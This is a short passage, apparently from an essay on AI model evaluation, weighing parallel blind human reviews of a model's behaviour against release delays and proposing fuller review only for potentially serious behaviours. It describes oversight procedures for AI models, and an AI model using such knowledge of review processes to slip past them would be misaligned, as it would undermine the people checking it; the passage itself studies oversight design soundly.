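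Blind reviewers can work at the same time, so if each review takes a day, five people finish in one day instead of the five they would need working in turn. The main drawback is that all five have to study the evidence properly. Extra tests and repeated assessments do cause delay, which can deprive users of a useful model or give a less careful rival an advantage. A company could limit the extra work and delay by reserving the fuller process for behaviors that might cause serious harm. Someone would first have to decide which behaviors those are, and that decision can go wrong in the same ways.
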